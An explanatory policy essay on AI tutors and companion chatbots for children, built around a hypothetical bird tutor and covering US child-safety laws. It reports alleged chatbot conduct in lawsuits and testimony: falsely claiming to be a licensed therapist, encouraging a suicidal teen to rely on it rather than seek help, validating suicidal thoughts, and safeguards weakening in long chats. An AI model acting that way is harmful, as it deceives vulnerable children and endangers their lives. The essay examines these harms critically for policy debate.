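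Adams also challenges the case for removing the character. She suggests that a blue monster unlike any real creature may help a child think of the experience as "cartoon, not real", and that a smooth, faceless, human-sounding voice might do the opposite. If so, taking away Wren's feathers could make the tutor seem *more* like a person. At a Digital Wellness Lab workshop on AI for young children, some participants thought a friendly non-human character could help children, and others thought it could create new confusion.

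### Five rules for Wren

The first rule is that the tutor keeps to a fixed subject. Adams wants a tutor to stick to teaching so that it does not become a companion "a child can pour anything into". Tiwari places tutoring between a smart speaker's set commands and a chatbot's unlimited talk, because children can ask follow-up questions, but only about what they are learning. She likes products that tell the child in advance what a session is about and end it within 10 to 20 minutes. Under this rule, Wren explains fractions and never asks about Jess. It could still ask what Nora would like to share out in eighths, just as Ello's tutor asks about a child's interests to connect them to the lesson.

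A fixed subject may also become legally important. The GUARD Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban minors from using AI chatbots, with narrow exceptions for single-subject educational tools such as a maths tutor, according to *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* (Mackie, 2026).

Wren must also be openly pretend. Adams thinks dependence begins when a child believes the program is real or loves her. Tiwari would accept a tutor that admits to being a program. She also describes a lighter fiction, such as a tutor from "Math World", which children know is made up, and contrasts it with the outright deception of a program that claims to be a child from the neighbourhood. Wren's nest is also light fiction, but riskier, because it is set on the roof of Nora's real school. If Nora asks whether Wren gets cold at night, it should reply that it is a drawing with a computer program behind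 it, that the nest is part of a story, and that it cannot feel cold. Brown would keep the backstory small and avoid any claim to feelings, so Wren would have to stop saying it is proud.

Ello's published commitments differ on how often its tutor reminds children that it is AI. On its safety page, Ello promises that the tutor "frequently reminds" them. Its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA) Notice*, published under American privacy law, sets a minimum of one reminder every three hours. A child who reads for twenty minutes a day would never reach three hours in one sitting, so she is sure to be reminded only if the company does more than its stated minimum.

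Under the rule on memory, the tutor remembers schoolwork and forgets what a child confides. Adams observes that an AI that remembers what a child told it yesterday appears to be in a relationship with the child, which is why she thinks dependence on AI could be deeper than dependence on a celebrity. Wren would keep the note about bottom numbers and discard the one about Jess. It wouldn't need to remember Pickle's name either, because it could ask the child to name a pet or a snack each time it needs an example.

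Ello draws this line more loosely. According to its *Children's Privacy Policy* (2026), Ello uses transcripts to remember what a child has worked on and what interests her. It keeps all transcripts for the life of the subscription plus three years, and it may keep a session flagged for safety for up to five years after the flag. Whatever a child confides therefore stays on file for years. There is good reason to keep some of the most worrying remarks, since an investigation may need them. Wren's operator would need a separate safety log that a few trained staff can open and the tutor cannot search.

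Wren should end each lesson by sending Nora to another person, for example by suggesting that she show someone at home how eight bits of biscuit make a whole. *Beyond the Engagement Trap*, from the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, Sesame Workshop's research centre, recommends systems that turn a child towards the people around her and give less help as she becomes more competent. Tiwari suggests rewarding a pause, with a message that the character needs to rest and that the child will get 800 coins if she comes back tomorrow. This would shorten the session, but Wren should not offer the coins, because they would give Nora a reason to open the app every day.

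Finally, the operator should judge Wren by what Nora learns. Adams says Ello watches whether a child can decode words she could not decode last month, and whether she will attempt maths problems she used to avoid. If a feature increases time in the app without improving learning, Ello treats this as a warning sign. A suitable measure for Wren would be whether Nora can add fractions without hints a month later. If the bird's chatter lengthens lessons and her score stays the same, the operator should remove the chatter.

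Adams acknowledges the commercial pressure against such a rule. A subscription business needs families to renew, and a child's love of the character gives them a reason to. Ello's privacy policy allows the company to collect aggregate figures on how often children open the app. These figures have innocent uses, but parents cannot see how much weight the company gives them. Publishing learning results would help, but Adams's article contains none.

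### When a child confides in the tutor

The main objection to this view is that a friendly character encourages children to confide in it, and a tutor limited to the lesson then has to turn them away. Ello's experience partly supports this. Adams writes that a "startling number" of children say "I love you" to the tutor, although the company designed it to avoid intimacy and it never says it back. If a child tells the character a painful secret and it returns to fractions, she may conclude that telling anyone was a mistake.

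Adams describes how Ello handled one such moment, when a child said that school had made them feel really dumb. The tutor said that this sounded really hard, reminded the child that it was an AI and not a person, and suggested a trusted grown-up or two to talk to. She defends the sympathetic opening by arguing that a child who has said something painful and felt heard is more likely to repeat it to a parent. That is plausible, but it is a clinician's judgement, and she reports no follow-up of the children. Şahin adds that a program should be able to end the conversation or move it to a suitable subject, and should explain why it cannot answer, so that the child knows what to expect next time.

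Suppose Nora types that Jess called her thick, that everyone laughed, and that Wren mustn't tell. A good reply might be: "That sounds really hard. I'm a computer program, so I can't sort this out with you, and I can't promise to keep it secret. Could you tell someone at home today, or your teacher? The fractions can wait." The reply doesn't ask what else Jess said, because more questions would draw Nora further into a conversation Wren can't handle. It is also honest about secrecy, because an adult may well hear about what happened.

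The operator's part begins after the tutor replies. At Ello, a classifier checks what children say in real time and alerts staff to anything concerning. Adams describes three levels of contact with parents. The lightest, which Ello is still building, would let parents look at what is happening whenever they choose. At the middle level, staff tell a parent something she would want to know, as they did when an upset child disclosed bullying. At the most serious level, Ello immediately alerts the parent or the appropriate authority if a child discloses abuse, thoughts of self-harm or immediate danger. Nora's message belongs at the middle level. If she keeps mentioning Jess, staff should notice the pattern in the safety log, since Wren won't have retained the earlier mentions.

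People disagree about how much to tell adults. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a study of companion programs, parents favoured broad oversight, while experts preferred cautious escalation in a crisis and safeguards aimed at the young person. Adams argues that a parent is the right person to hold the confidences of a child aged five to nine, and that the harder questions about privacy arise in the teenage years. This seems right for most nine-year-olds, but Tiwari warns that designers cannot assume that every child has a caring adult at home. If Nora were afraid of someone in her family, an automatic message to her parents could put her in danger. A trained person therefore has to choose who receives the alert, and in an English school it should go to the safeguarding lead.

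A hand-over like this makes the objection much weaker, because a child may be better off telling a secret to a bird than to nobody if the secret then reaches a capable adult. But an operator that gives its tutor a friendly character has to pay for staff to receive these hand-overs during the hours when children use it. An operator that cannot afford the staff has a strong reason to choose the plain version.

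### The claims the view depends on

Adams concedes that research remains limited and that every company in the field, Ello included, is running an experiment on children. The case for Wren depends on several claims that evidence could overturn:

- Children learn more with the character than with the same tutor and the same record of schoolwork in a plain style. Enjoyment alone would not justify the added risk.
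- A child of Nora's age can enjoy the pretence without coming to believe that Wren has feelings, even after months of replies addressed to her by name.
- The five rules keep a child's fondness for the character from growing into emotional dependence, including in lonely children.
- The model goes on following the rules in long conversations, after software updates, and when a child pushes against them.
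- Children who confide in the tutor do go on to talk to an adult, and the alerts reach someone able to help.

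## The case for keeping persistent companions away from children

Researchers have not yet established most of the claims on which the case for Wren depends, and some lawmakers and parents conclude that children should not use programs like it until they do. These critics do not object to software that teaches fractions, but they would keep a persistent companion from everyone under 18, whatever subject it teaches. Improving Wren's behavior would not satisfy them, because they consider the relationship itself the hazard.

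The argument starts with claims by several parents, made to courts or Congress, that a chatbot contributed to their child's death. Some of these claims may be wrong, but the companies have no proof that a companion is safe for a child over months or years of use. Even Adams, who wants characters in tutors, concedes that every company in the field is running an experiment on children.

A child cannot consent to that experiment. Nora does not know the risks, and she would be weighing them while talking to a bird she likes. Parents usually consent on a child's behalf, but they can only do so properly if someone has told them what might go wrong. Maria Raine, whose son Adam died after months of conversations with ChatGPT, said that "so many of us parents did not understand the dangers back then", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots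 safer* (2026). A company could release Wren to the public without meeting the requirements for testing a drug on children, which are to satisfy an ethics committee and explain the risks to parents in writing before the trial, and to stop if the children come to harm.

Children also seem to lose little by waiting. A plain tutor can still teach Nora to add eighths and remember that she gets the bottom numbers wrong. If the character later turns out to help, she will have missed some enjoyment and perhaps some learning. But if she gets the character now and the parents are right about the harm, some of it can't be undone. This argument would be considerably weaker if a character added a lot to learning.

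### Two deaths and what the parents allege

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from the Californian advocacy group Children Now, says he had a romantic, sexual and emotional relationship with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, the start-up that made the chatbot, and claimed among other things that its design was addictive. She later told a Senate committee that the chatbot had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and that when Sewell shared suicidal thoughts, it encouraged him to turn to it instead of seeking help (Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*). Google and Character.AI settled her suit and others in January 2026 (The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*), so no jury will decide whether her account is right.

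Adam Raine died by suicide in California in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and given him dangerous information. Newspapers still reported these claims as allegations in September 2026, when California named a law after Adam, which OpenAI publicly supported. According to The Straits Times' *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*, OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards became "less reliable" in longer exchanges and has said it intends to improve them.

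Mandi Furniss told the same committee that her teenager became paranoid and needed residential treatment after using chatbots that isolated him from his family. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, claiming that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, according to an Associated Press report that Broadband Breakfast carried.

These cases justify serious concern, but they are poor evidence of how often companions harm children. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and nobody can calculate a rate from a few families who came forward. The cases also involved teenagers using general chatbots or companion apps, rather than younger children using tutors.

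Adam's case bears more directly on tutors than Sewell's does. His family told the committee that he first used ChatGPT for homework and that it gradually became his confidant. Common Sense Media warned of this shift from schoolwork to personal matters without giving a source, and one family's account does not show that it is common. The case also complicates the argument against personas, because ChatGPT had no character or backstory. On the parents' account, it became a companion through the topics it would discuss and how long it would discuss them. A law that covers only named characters could exclude the program Adam used.

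### California's ban on chatbot toys

California has applied the argument for exclusion to toys through Senate Bill 867, a moratorium on AI toys. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, after the state senate approved the final version 39 to 0. In *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, the office of state senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, says he was responding to large numbers of teddy bears and similar toys that run on the same technology as ordinary chatbots. His office cites researchers who found that such toys would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth.

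GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the enacted text, which bans anyone from manufacturing, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, offering one to a retailer, or possessing one with intent to sell it. Families may keep such toys if they already own them. The law counts a physical product as a toy if a company designs, makes or markets it for under-16s to play with. An earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), covered toys for anyone under 18. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2031.

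The National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) explains that a toy with a covered chatbot stays illegal even if the manufacturer adds content filters, parental controls or session limits. To comply, the manufacturer has to change what the toy can do so that it no longer meets the bill's definition. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

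If Wren's operator put the same software into a stuffed bird meant for children to play with, it could not sell the bird in California, even as a learning companion. The ban does not cover the tablet version because it is not a toy, although Nora might confide in either. If the relationship is what does the harm, it is strange to ban one and not the other. The distinction makes more sense if legislators were most worried about very young children, who may take a soft toy to bed and cannot read a warning on a screen.

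The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in its testimony *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the ban is overly broad, would deny children potentially beneficial technology, and would discourage investment and collaboration within the industry. Supporters of the bill can reply that the ban is temporary and that companies were already selling the toys without adequate safeguards.

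A temporary ban fits the argument that nobody has shown these products to be safe, but only if someone uses the four years to study whether they are. SB 867 does not commission a study or specify what evidence of safety would be required by 2031. It may even hinder such research, since a California laboratory that built a talking toy to test with children might violate the ban on manufacturing them. New York lawmakers have proposed their own five-year moratorium.

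### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would extend exclusion nationwide and to software as well as toys. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and others on 28 October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a narrower version 22–0 on 30 April 2026. Several parents whose children had died or harmed themselves attended the vote, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

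The replacement, in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), would require everyone who uses an AI companion to have an account. On the day the law took effect, the operator would have to freeze all existing accounts and unlock each one only after verifying that its owner was an adult. It would check new users in the same way and repeat the checks periodically. If a check showed that a user was a minor, the operator would have to shut her out, even if her parents gave permission.

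A violation could cost the operator up to $250,000. Both the federal and state attorneys general could sue, and state laws that protect users at least as well would remain in force. Separate criminal provisions would apply to companies that knowingly or recklessly offer any chatbot, companion or not, that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to harm themselves or others.

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May 2026 (Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025)), but it appears not to have had a floor vote by the start of December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will by then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). That need not hurt the bill, which has sponsors from both parties, and a House version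 has one sponsor from each. But Senator Ted Cruz, who voted for the bill in committee, had introduced a competing bill days earlier, built around family accounts that parents manage. The House has also passed a package of digital safety bills, which several senators consider "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### What counts as a companion

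A ban on companions needs a definition that covers the program in Garcia's lawsuit but not a spelling drill. Three American texts define companions very differently.

The GUARD Act's definition covers a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user and meets at least one of two further conditions. The first is that it persistently suggests affection or attachment, or takes part in exchanges in which the user discloses emotions. The second is that it presents a "persistent identity, persona, or character" while holding itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The bill does not count a program as a chatbot if it gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot respond on a range of topics outside a narrow purpose.

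The test in the original bill was what the program was *designed* to encourage, and some reports of the committee vote still used that wording. Under the replacement wording, an operator could not defend Wren by saying it had meant to build a tutor. Telling children that Wren is made up would not help much either. Tiwari would allow a tutor that children know to be fictional, but a bird that openly presents itself as a storybook character is "holding itself out" as a fictional character. The operator has a better defence under the first step of the definition, because a bird that demonstrates fractions and says nothing personal arguably does not simulate a relationship, however many lessons it appears in.

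California's definition of a companion, in section 22601 of its Business and Professions Code, is based on what the system can do. It covers an AI system that responds adaptively in a human-like way and can meet the user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and by keeping a relationship going across conversations. The word "including" is ambiguous. A companion may need to have both features, or they may only be examples of how a program might meet social needs. The National Law Review's checklist for companies treats them as features to look for together. The section excludes some business tools, voice assistants that do not sustain a relationship, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game.

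New York has two definitions of a companion chatbot. Its 2025 law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, based partly on whether they retain information from earlier sessions, an approach close to California's. The law that Hochul signed in October 2026 uses the much wider definition described earlier, which covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation. This newer law treats nearly every chatbot as a companion and restricts what it may do with a minor, while California and Congress try to separate companions from other chatbots.

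The table applies the three current texts to Wren in its full version, on a tablet, with all its features on.

| Feature of Wren | GUARD Act, committee text | California, section 22601 | New York, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies written by a language model | Necessary, but not enough | Helps to make replies adaptive and human-like | Enough to bring Wren in |
| Name, bird character and nest | A persistent character, held out as fictional | An anthropomorphic feature | Makes no difference to scope |
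| "Good to see you" and "I'm proud of you" | Suggests affection if it keeps happening | Human-like, and may meet a social need | Makes no difference to scope |
| Asking about the quarrel with Jess | Invites an emotional disclosure | Strong evidence that Wren can meet social needs | Makes no difference to scope |
| Notes about Pickle and Jess | Not in the definition, but they make the relationship look sustained | Help to sustain a relationship across sessions | Makes no difference to scope |
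| Record of fraction mistakes | Not in the definition | Probably not a relationship by itself | Makes no difference to scope |
| Single change most likely to take Wren out | Make it unable to discuss anything but maths | Start every conversation afresh | Replace the model with lines that people wrote |
| Result if Wren stays in | No one under 18 may use it | Safety duties for the app, and a sales ban if it is a toy | Twelve prohibited features |

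Even without the bird or a name, a tutor that said it was proud of Nora and asked about Jess could still be a companion under the GUARD Act, because the bill treats either affection or a persona as sufficient. Limiting Wren to maths works better because it takes the tutor outside the bill's definition of a chatbot. But the program must be *unable* to respond on other topics, and an instruction to stick to maths may not achieve that if a persistent child can get around it. The operator would probably need a separate filter that blocks everything else. The filter could still allow one fixed message telling a distressed child to speak to an adult, since a single stock reply hardly amounts to a range of topics.

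A maths tutor would also fall outside the bill this way. The text does not mention education, although the bill is often described as having an exception for educational tools. A tutor that covers every subject might be too broad for the exclusion, but it would still be legal for children if it did not simulate a relationship.

Memory matters most under California's definition of a companion. If Wren greeted Nora as a stranger every day, it would have difficulty sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The operator could still use Nora's record of mistakes to choose the next problem, as long as Wren did not talk about past sessions as a friend would. This change would probably take Wren outside the definition if a companion must have both of the features it lists. If those features are only examples, Wren might be warm enough to meet a child's social needs within one afternoon,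 and Nora would still remember it afterward.

Wren would still fall under New York's law if the operator switched off its character, affection and notes. Those changes would help Wren comply, but the law also covers plain tutors. To take Wren outside the law entirely, the operator would have to script every reply, as Xu and PBS KIDS did with the cartoon bunny Elinor. A full script would also take Wren outside the GUARD Act, which covers only responses that are "not fully predetermined", and probably outside California's definition if the script stayed on fractions. The operator could keep the feathers and the nest in all three cases, but Wren could no longer answer questions that nobody had foreseen.

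### Schools

None of these texts exempts primary or secondary schools. The GUARD Act comes closest, perhaps by accident. It applies to companies that make a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers". If an operator licensed Wren only to schools, it could argue that the school is its customer and that it offers nothing to the public. The original bill would have ruled out this argument, because it covered anyone who made a chatbot available to individuals in the United States. Under the replacement, Nora might lose Wren on her tablet at home but keep it on her laptop at school. The same wording would probably let researchers test whether companions are safe in a closed trial with children.

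Section 22601 does not mention schools either. Adam's Law uses that section's definition of a companion chatbot to impose safety duties on operators from July 2027. It excludes a college or university that provides a chatbot exclusively for educational settings, but not a school that Nora could attend (GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026)). Adam's Law also defines persistent conversational memory, and that definition excludes information needed to enable user preferences, "including, but not limited to, educational settings". A tutor's record of schoolwork may fall under this exclusion, but the phrase could also mean only the settings a user picks in a menu.

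New York's law does not prevent a school from using an AI tutor, but the same restrictions apply there as at home. Tech:NYC, which represents the state's technology companies, said after the signing that children's safety "should not mean cutting them off from tools that help them learn", according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026).

### Breadth and identity checks

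The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that the revised GUARD Act is narrower than the original but still opposes it over privacy and free expression. It argues that important definitions remain unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*.

The part of the bill's definition about emotional disclosures could cover general chatbots. A 17-year-old using one to revise for an exam may type that she is terrified of failing. A kind answer responds to an emotional disclosure, and the bill does not specify how many such answers amount to simulating an emotional interaction. With a possible penalty of $250,000 for each violation, a cautious company might bar all minors or make its chatbot brusque with everyone. Either choice would affect many more programs than the ones the parents complained about.

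The second complaint is that an operator has to check adults' ages too in order to keep minors out. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, urged the committee to reject the bill because of the risks of collecting identity documents on a large scale. U.S. Senator Alex Padilla of California (not the state senator with the same surname who wrote the toy bill) voted for the bill but said he had "questions and concerns" about data security. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank ITIF, goes further and calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective measures copied from social media policy. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

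Supporters have addressed some of these objections in the text. The first version would have required age checks for every chatbot, but the committee restricted them to companions. It also dropped the offence of merely offering a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. A bank, a phone's operating system or an app store that has already checked an adult's age can confirm it to the operator, so she need not show the operator a passport. The operator may collect only the minimum data, must encrypt it in transit, and may not sell or share it. Typing in a date of birth is not enough, because a 14-year-old can type a false one.

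These limits reduce the danger of a leak but do not preserve anonymity. The operator may keep age data for as long as it reasonably needs to "maintain compliance", and a company facing repeated checks and large penalties could interpret that broadly. New York offers more protection. Operators there must provide at least one method that does not rely on government identification and lets the user remain anonymous to them, and they must delete the information once they have determined the user's age.

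The identity problem hardly affects Wren, because its operator already knows that its users are children and would not need to check their identification. To tell whether the ban applied, the operator would only need to know whether Wren counted as a companion. Vague definitions are therefore the more serious problem for a children's tutor. Congress could fix much of that problem by stating that a tutor may keep a record of schoolwork and respond to distress by directing a child to an adult.

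Supporters also reject the idea that existing parental supervision is enough. A spokesperson for Blake Moore, the Republican who introduced the House version, said that young people's reliance on chatbots for connection was hindering critical stages of their development. His office cited an American Psychological Association report that found young people are less likely than adults to vet what a chatbot tells them. Hawley described the parents who testified as "all engaged parents" whom others unjustly blame. The parents said they were paying attention and still did not see what was happening. But some of them had few tools for seeing it, so their experience is better evidence about the products of 2024 and 2025 than about what parents could do with better controls.

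## The case for parental choice under strict defaults

With better controls, different parents would choose different settings. One family may want Wren to teach fractions and nothing else, while another may be glad that it asks about the dog. Supporters of parental choice would let each family decide, but they would have the law set safe defaults that apply until a parent changes them.

The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, a brief from a conservative American think tank, starts from the differences between parents. Some will want their children to use an AI only as a maths tutor, and others will want to be told only if their child talks about self-harm. The institute would link every child's account to a parent's by default, because a child can otherwise open an account that her parents never learn about. The parent could then choose how much of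 the conversation to see and which topics to allow, perhaps by typing a sentence into a text box. Companies would also have to publish regular figures on the risks they have found and how well their safeguards work.

The institute proposes no fixed limits on memory or time, so a parent who never opened the settings would rely on whatever the company chose. California's Adam's Law directly addresses this situation.

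### From reminders to defaults

California began with a lighter law, SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), it was the first companion-chatbot law with protections specifically for minors. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit content. Every operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Before the bill passed, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits.

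Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, at about the same time. It would have barred companion chatbots for under-18s unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations and putting a child's approval ahead of accuracy or safety. Technology companies objected that no general chatbot could meet this test. A weight-loss tip might help one teenager and encourage an eating disorder in another, and the company might have no way to tell them apart. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), Newsom warned that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He added that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely and can't if the law keeps them away from it. That second reason is stronger for general chatbots than for Wren, since Nora could learn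 what AI is from a plain tutor.

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Child-safety groups objected to its text and to OpenAI's role in writing it, and the two sponsors halted the effort (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). Legislators then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which became Adam's Law. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*). Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, the same day as the moratorium on chatbot toys.

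Newsom objected to AB 1064's test, under which the possibility of a bad reply could have kept a product away from children. The new law instead requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed conduct, so a single bad reply does not by itself prove a violation.

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, but most of the replacements don't apply until 1 July, according to the National Law Review. Read on its own, the text appears to leave California's children with less protection for those six months than they had in 2026. The procedure for suicidal users stays in force throughout, as does the duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI when a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

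### What Wren may remember

With every feature on, Wren would probably count as a companion under California's definition. If it does, its operator must, from July, switch off persistent conversational memory for Nora so that Wren does not draw on earlier conversations, and only a parent can switch the memory on. The enacted text on GovBuddy exempts user preferences, educational settings, and information needed to keep the child safe, identify her or maintain the device's configuration.

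| What Wren would use | Before a parent acts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's name and account | Allowed | Identifies her |
| Her year group and her choice to have questions read aloud | Allowed | Preferences and settings |
| What she typed five minutes ago | Allowed | Part of the present conversation |
| An earlier message suggesting that she is in danger | Allowed where necessary | Protects her safety |
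| Her habit of adding the bottom numbers | Unclear | Perhaps an educational setting, perhaps a memory of earlier chats |
| Pickle the dog | Off | Comes from an earlier chat |
| The quarrel with Jess | Off | Comes from an earlier chat |

The unclear row matters most for a tutor. An operator could argue that a record of mistakes is more of an educational setting than any menu option, because it determines the level of the next lesson. But "educational setting" could also mean a place, as it does in the law's exemption for colleges.

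A cautious operator could get round the problem by having Nora enter her answers on a worksheet, marking them with ordinary software, and choosing Thursday's questions from the marks. A mark sheet doesn't obviously count as a prior conversation. Wren would lose only what Nora said in the chat about how she got to 5/16, though that kind of explanation is sometimes the most useful part.

The default restricts how Wren uses earlier conversations but does not require the operator to delete them. The June version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed would have started the chatbot in an "ephemeral mode", with the operator erasing every conversation within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. The final law dropped this. The operator can therefore keep the transcript about Jess on its server while Wren behaves as if it had no record of her. The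 operator may not sell a child's personal information from the chatbot, and may generally use or share it only to provide the service, protect safety and security, or meet legal obligations.

The rule changes at 16. An older teenager may reopen a saved conversation without this counting as persistent memory, provided that the operator doesn't use saved conversations to build a lasting profile of her. The rule also seems to let an operator turn on full memory by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, though the wording is awkward. The operator would need effective guardrails to keep the chatbot's safety measures from weakening as memory builds up, which legislators evidently thought could happen. Examples in the text include a limit on the number of turns in a conversation and a control that stops the program from recalling or extending earlier talk on topics the operator considers risky for children.

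### Time, notifications and the parent's account

By default, a child may spend up to an hour in one continuous session and two hours a day on all of an operator's companion chatbots together. Nora's fractions take twenty minutes, so she might never notice either limit. These defaults would stop an all-night conversation, but they were not designed to prevent attachment. Two hours a day is 14 hours a week, enough for a nine-year-old to grow fond of a bird character. The law sets no minimum break between sessions, and the daily limit starts again if she switches to another company's app.

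Push notifications are off as well. Wren couldn't message Nora's tablet to say that it missed her, or even that she had five sums left. The June version would have blocked notifications only at night and during school hours.

A parent can change any of these defaults and can block a child under 16 from using the chatbot. The law gives no such power over a 16- or 17-year-old. If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay locked. This protects a child whose parents have never heard of the app, but it is inconvenient in a school, because a teacher who wants Wren to remember last week's lesson cannot switch memory on.

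Locked defaults also depend on the operator knowing who each account belongs to. An operator must either find out users' ages or treat everyone as a child. To find out ages, it would normally rely on a signal from the phone or computer. A parent sets up this signal once, and it reveals the child's age bracket but not her identity. Treating everyone as a child looks simpler for a tutor like Wren, but the text, read literally, then forbids any change to the defaults unless the operator knows that the user is an adult. An operator that treated everyone as a child might therefore be unable to offer parents the choice.

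According to the committee's analysis, TechNet objects that the limits suit a companion better than a homework tool. California's definition is broad enough to include general assistants, so a 17-year-old writing a history essay could run out of time halfway through. Her parents could lift the limit only if they had linked their account before the deadline.

### What a parent cannot switch on

Adam's Law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent certain chatbot conduct, regardless of what parents want. This conduct includes sexual material, romantic interest in the child, and encouragement of self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or harm to others. It also includes coaxing the child to spend money to keep the relationship going, slipping improper advertising into the conversation, helping the child get around parental controls, and discouraging the child from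 taking a health or safety worry to an adult.

Several other entries concern things a friendly tutor might easily say:

- "I'm proud of you" arguably claims that the program can feel emotion, and so does a complaint about a cold nest.
- "Nobody understands you like I do" claims a special relationship with the child.
- "Come back every day!" suggests that she needs to return frequently.
- "You're a genius" is excessive praise for one correct sum.
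- "You can always talk to me when you're sad" encourages her to rely on the program for emotional support.

The list also bars attempts to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, except by regulated medical products. If Wren told Nora that her trouble with numbers looked like dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects arithmetic, that might count as attempting a diagnosis. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that this rule does not separate harmful conduct from ordinary, well-meant conversation. The operator's safest course is to have Wren describe Nora's mistake and leave any diagnosis to a professional.

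Parents still have much more choice than New York gives them. Wren may keep its name, its feathers and its nest, as long as it doesn't claim to feel cold there. It may call itself Nora's tutor and tell her which puzzle it would pick. If her parents turn memory on, Wren may ask about Jess, which no parent in New York can permit, but it must not make itself the one Nora takes her troubles to. The law expressly allows it to give her suitable information about bullying.

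### Assessment, audit and penalties

Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion, the operator must assess the risks to children in writing and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must consider physical and financial harm, severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", highly offensive invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must also describe how it tested for these harms and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify not running its own tests. Moving Wren to a new language model would probably count as a substantial modification if the bird then behaved differently.

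This partly answers the complaint that companies release companions without any proof of safety, but the operator does the assessment itself, and no official has to approve the result before children use the product. The June version would also have required annual assessments that took account of children's ages and data from actual use. Without those requirements, an operator could assess Wren once, before release, and never measure what happens to a child who has used it for a year. The opponents' coalition had called annual assessments impracticable, and it doubted that anyone could apply the standard of "a reasonable child" when children develop so differently.

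Independent audits provide a slow outside check. The first is due by 1 January 2029 or before the product's first public release, whichever is later, and further audits follow every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a modification that its own assessment finds riskier. The attorney general and the public get summaries, but the attorney general can get the full report only by requesting it for cause. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A start-up that made Wren would almost certainly be exempt, so families would depend on its own assessment for the product's first five years.

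Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If Wren's operator carelessly left memory on for 2,000 children, it could owe $10 million. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, or a parent can sue on her behalf. Emotional harm has to amount to serious distress, and financial harm has to exceed $1,000. Families can sue over the defaults, the crisis procedure and the listed conduct, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. They also cannot claim SB 243's minimum of $1,000 per violation under the new law.

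### How much to require of companies

Ambrose, who objected to bans and age checks in a piece published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), would give parents the tools but drop most of the mandatory settings. Under her plan, a parent could set a "child flag" on a device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. Companies would disclose paid content, handle conversations about suicide properly, and give parents controls over time, privacy and rewards. Congress would pay for research on how companions affect children.

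Ambrose argues that what is harmful for one child may be valuable for another. Rewards can be healthy when a tutor celebrates a good mark, but not when it acts sad because the child missed a day. She would also have parents decide about rewards and flattering language. She calls government time limits a blunt mandate that undermines parents' authority, and points out that children can evade them by opening a second account.

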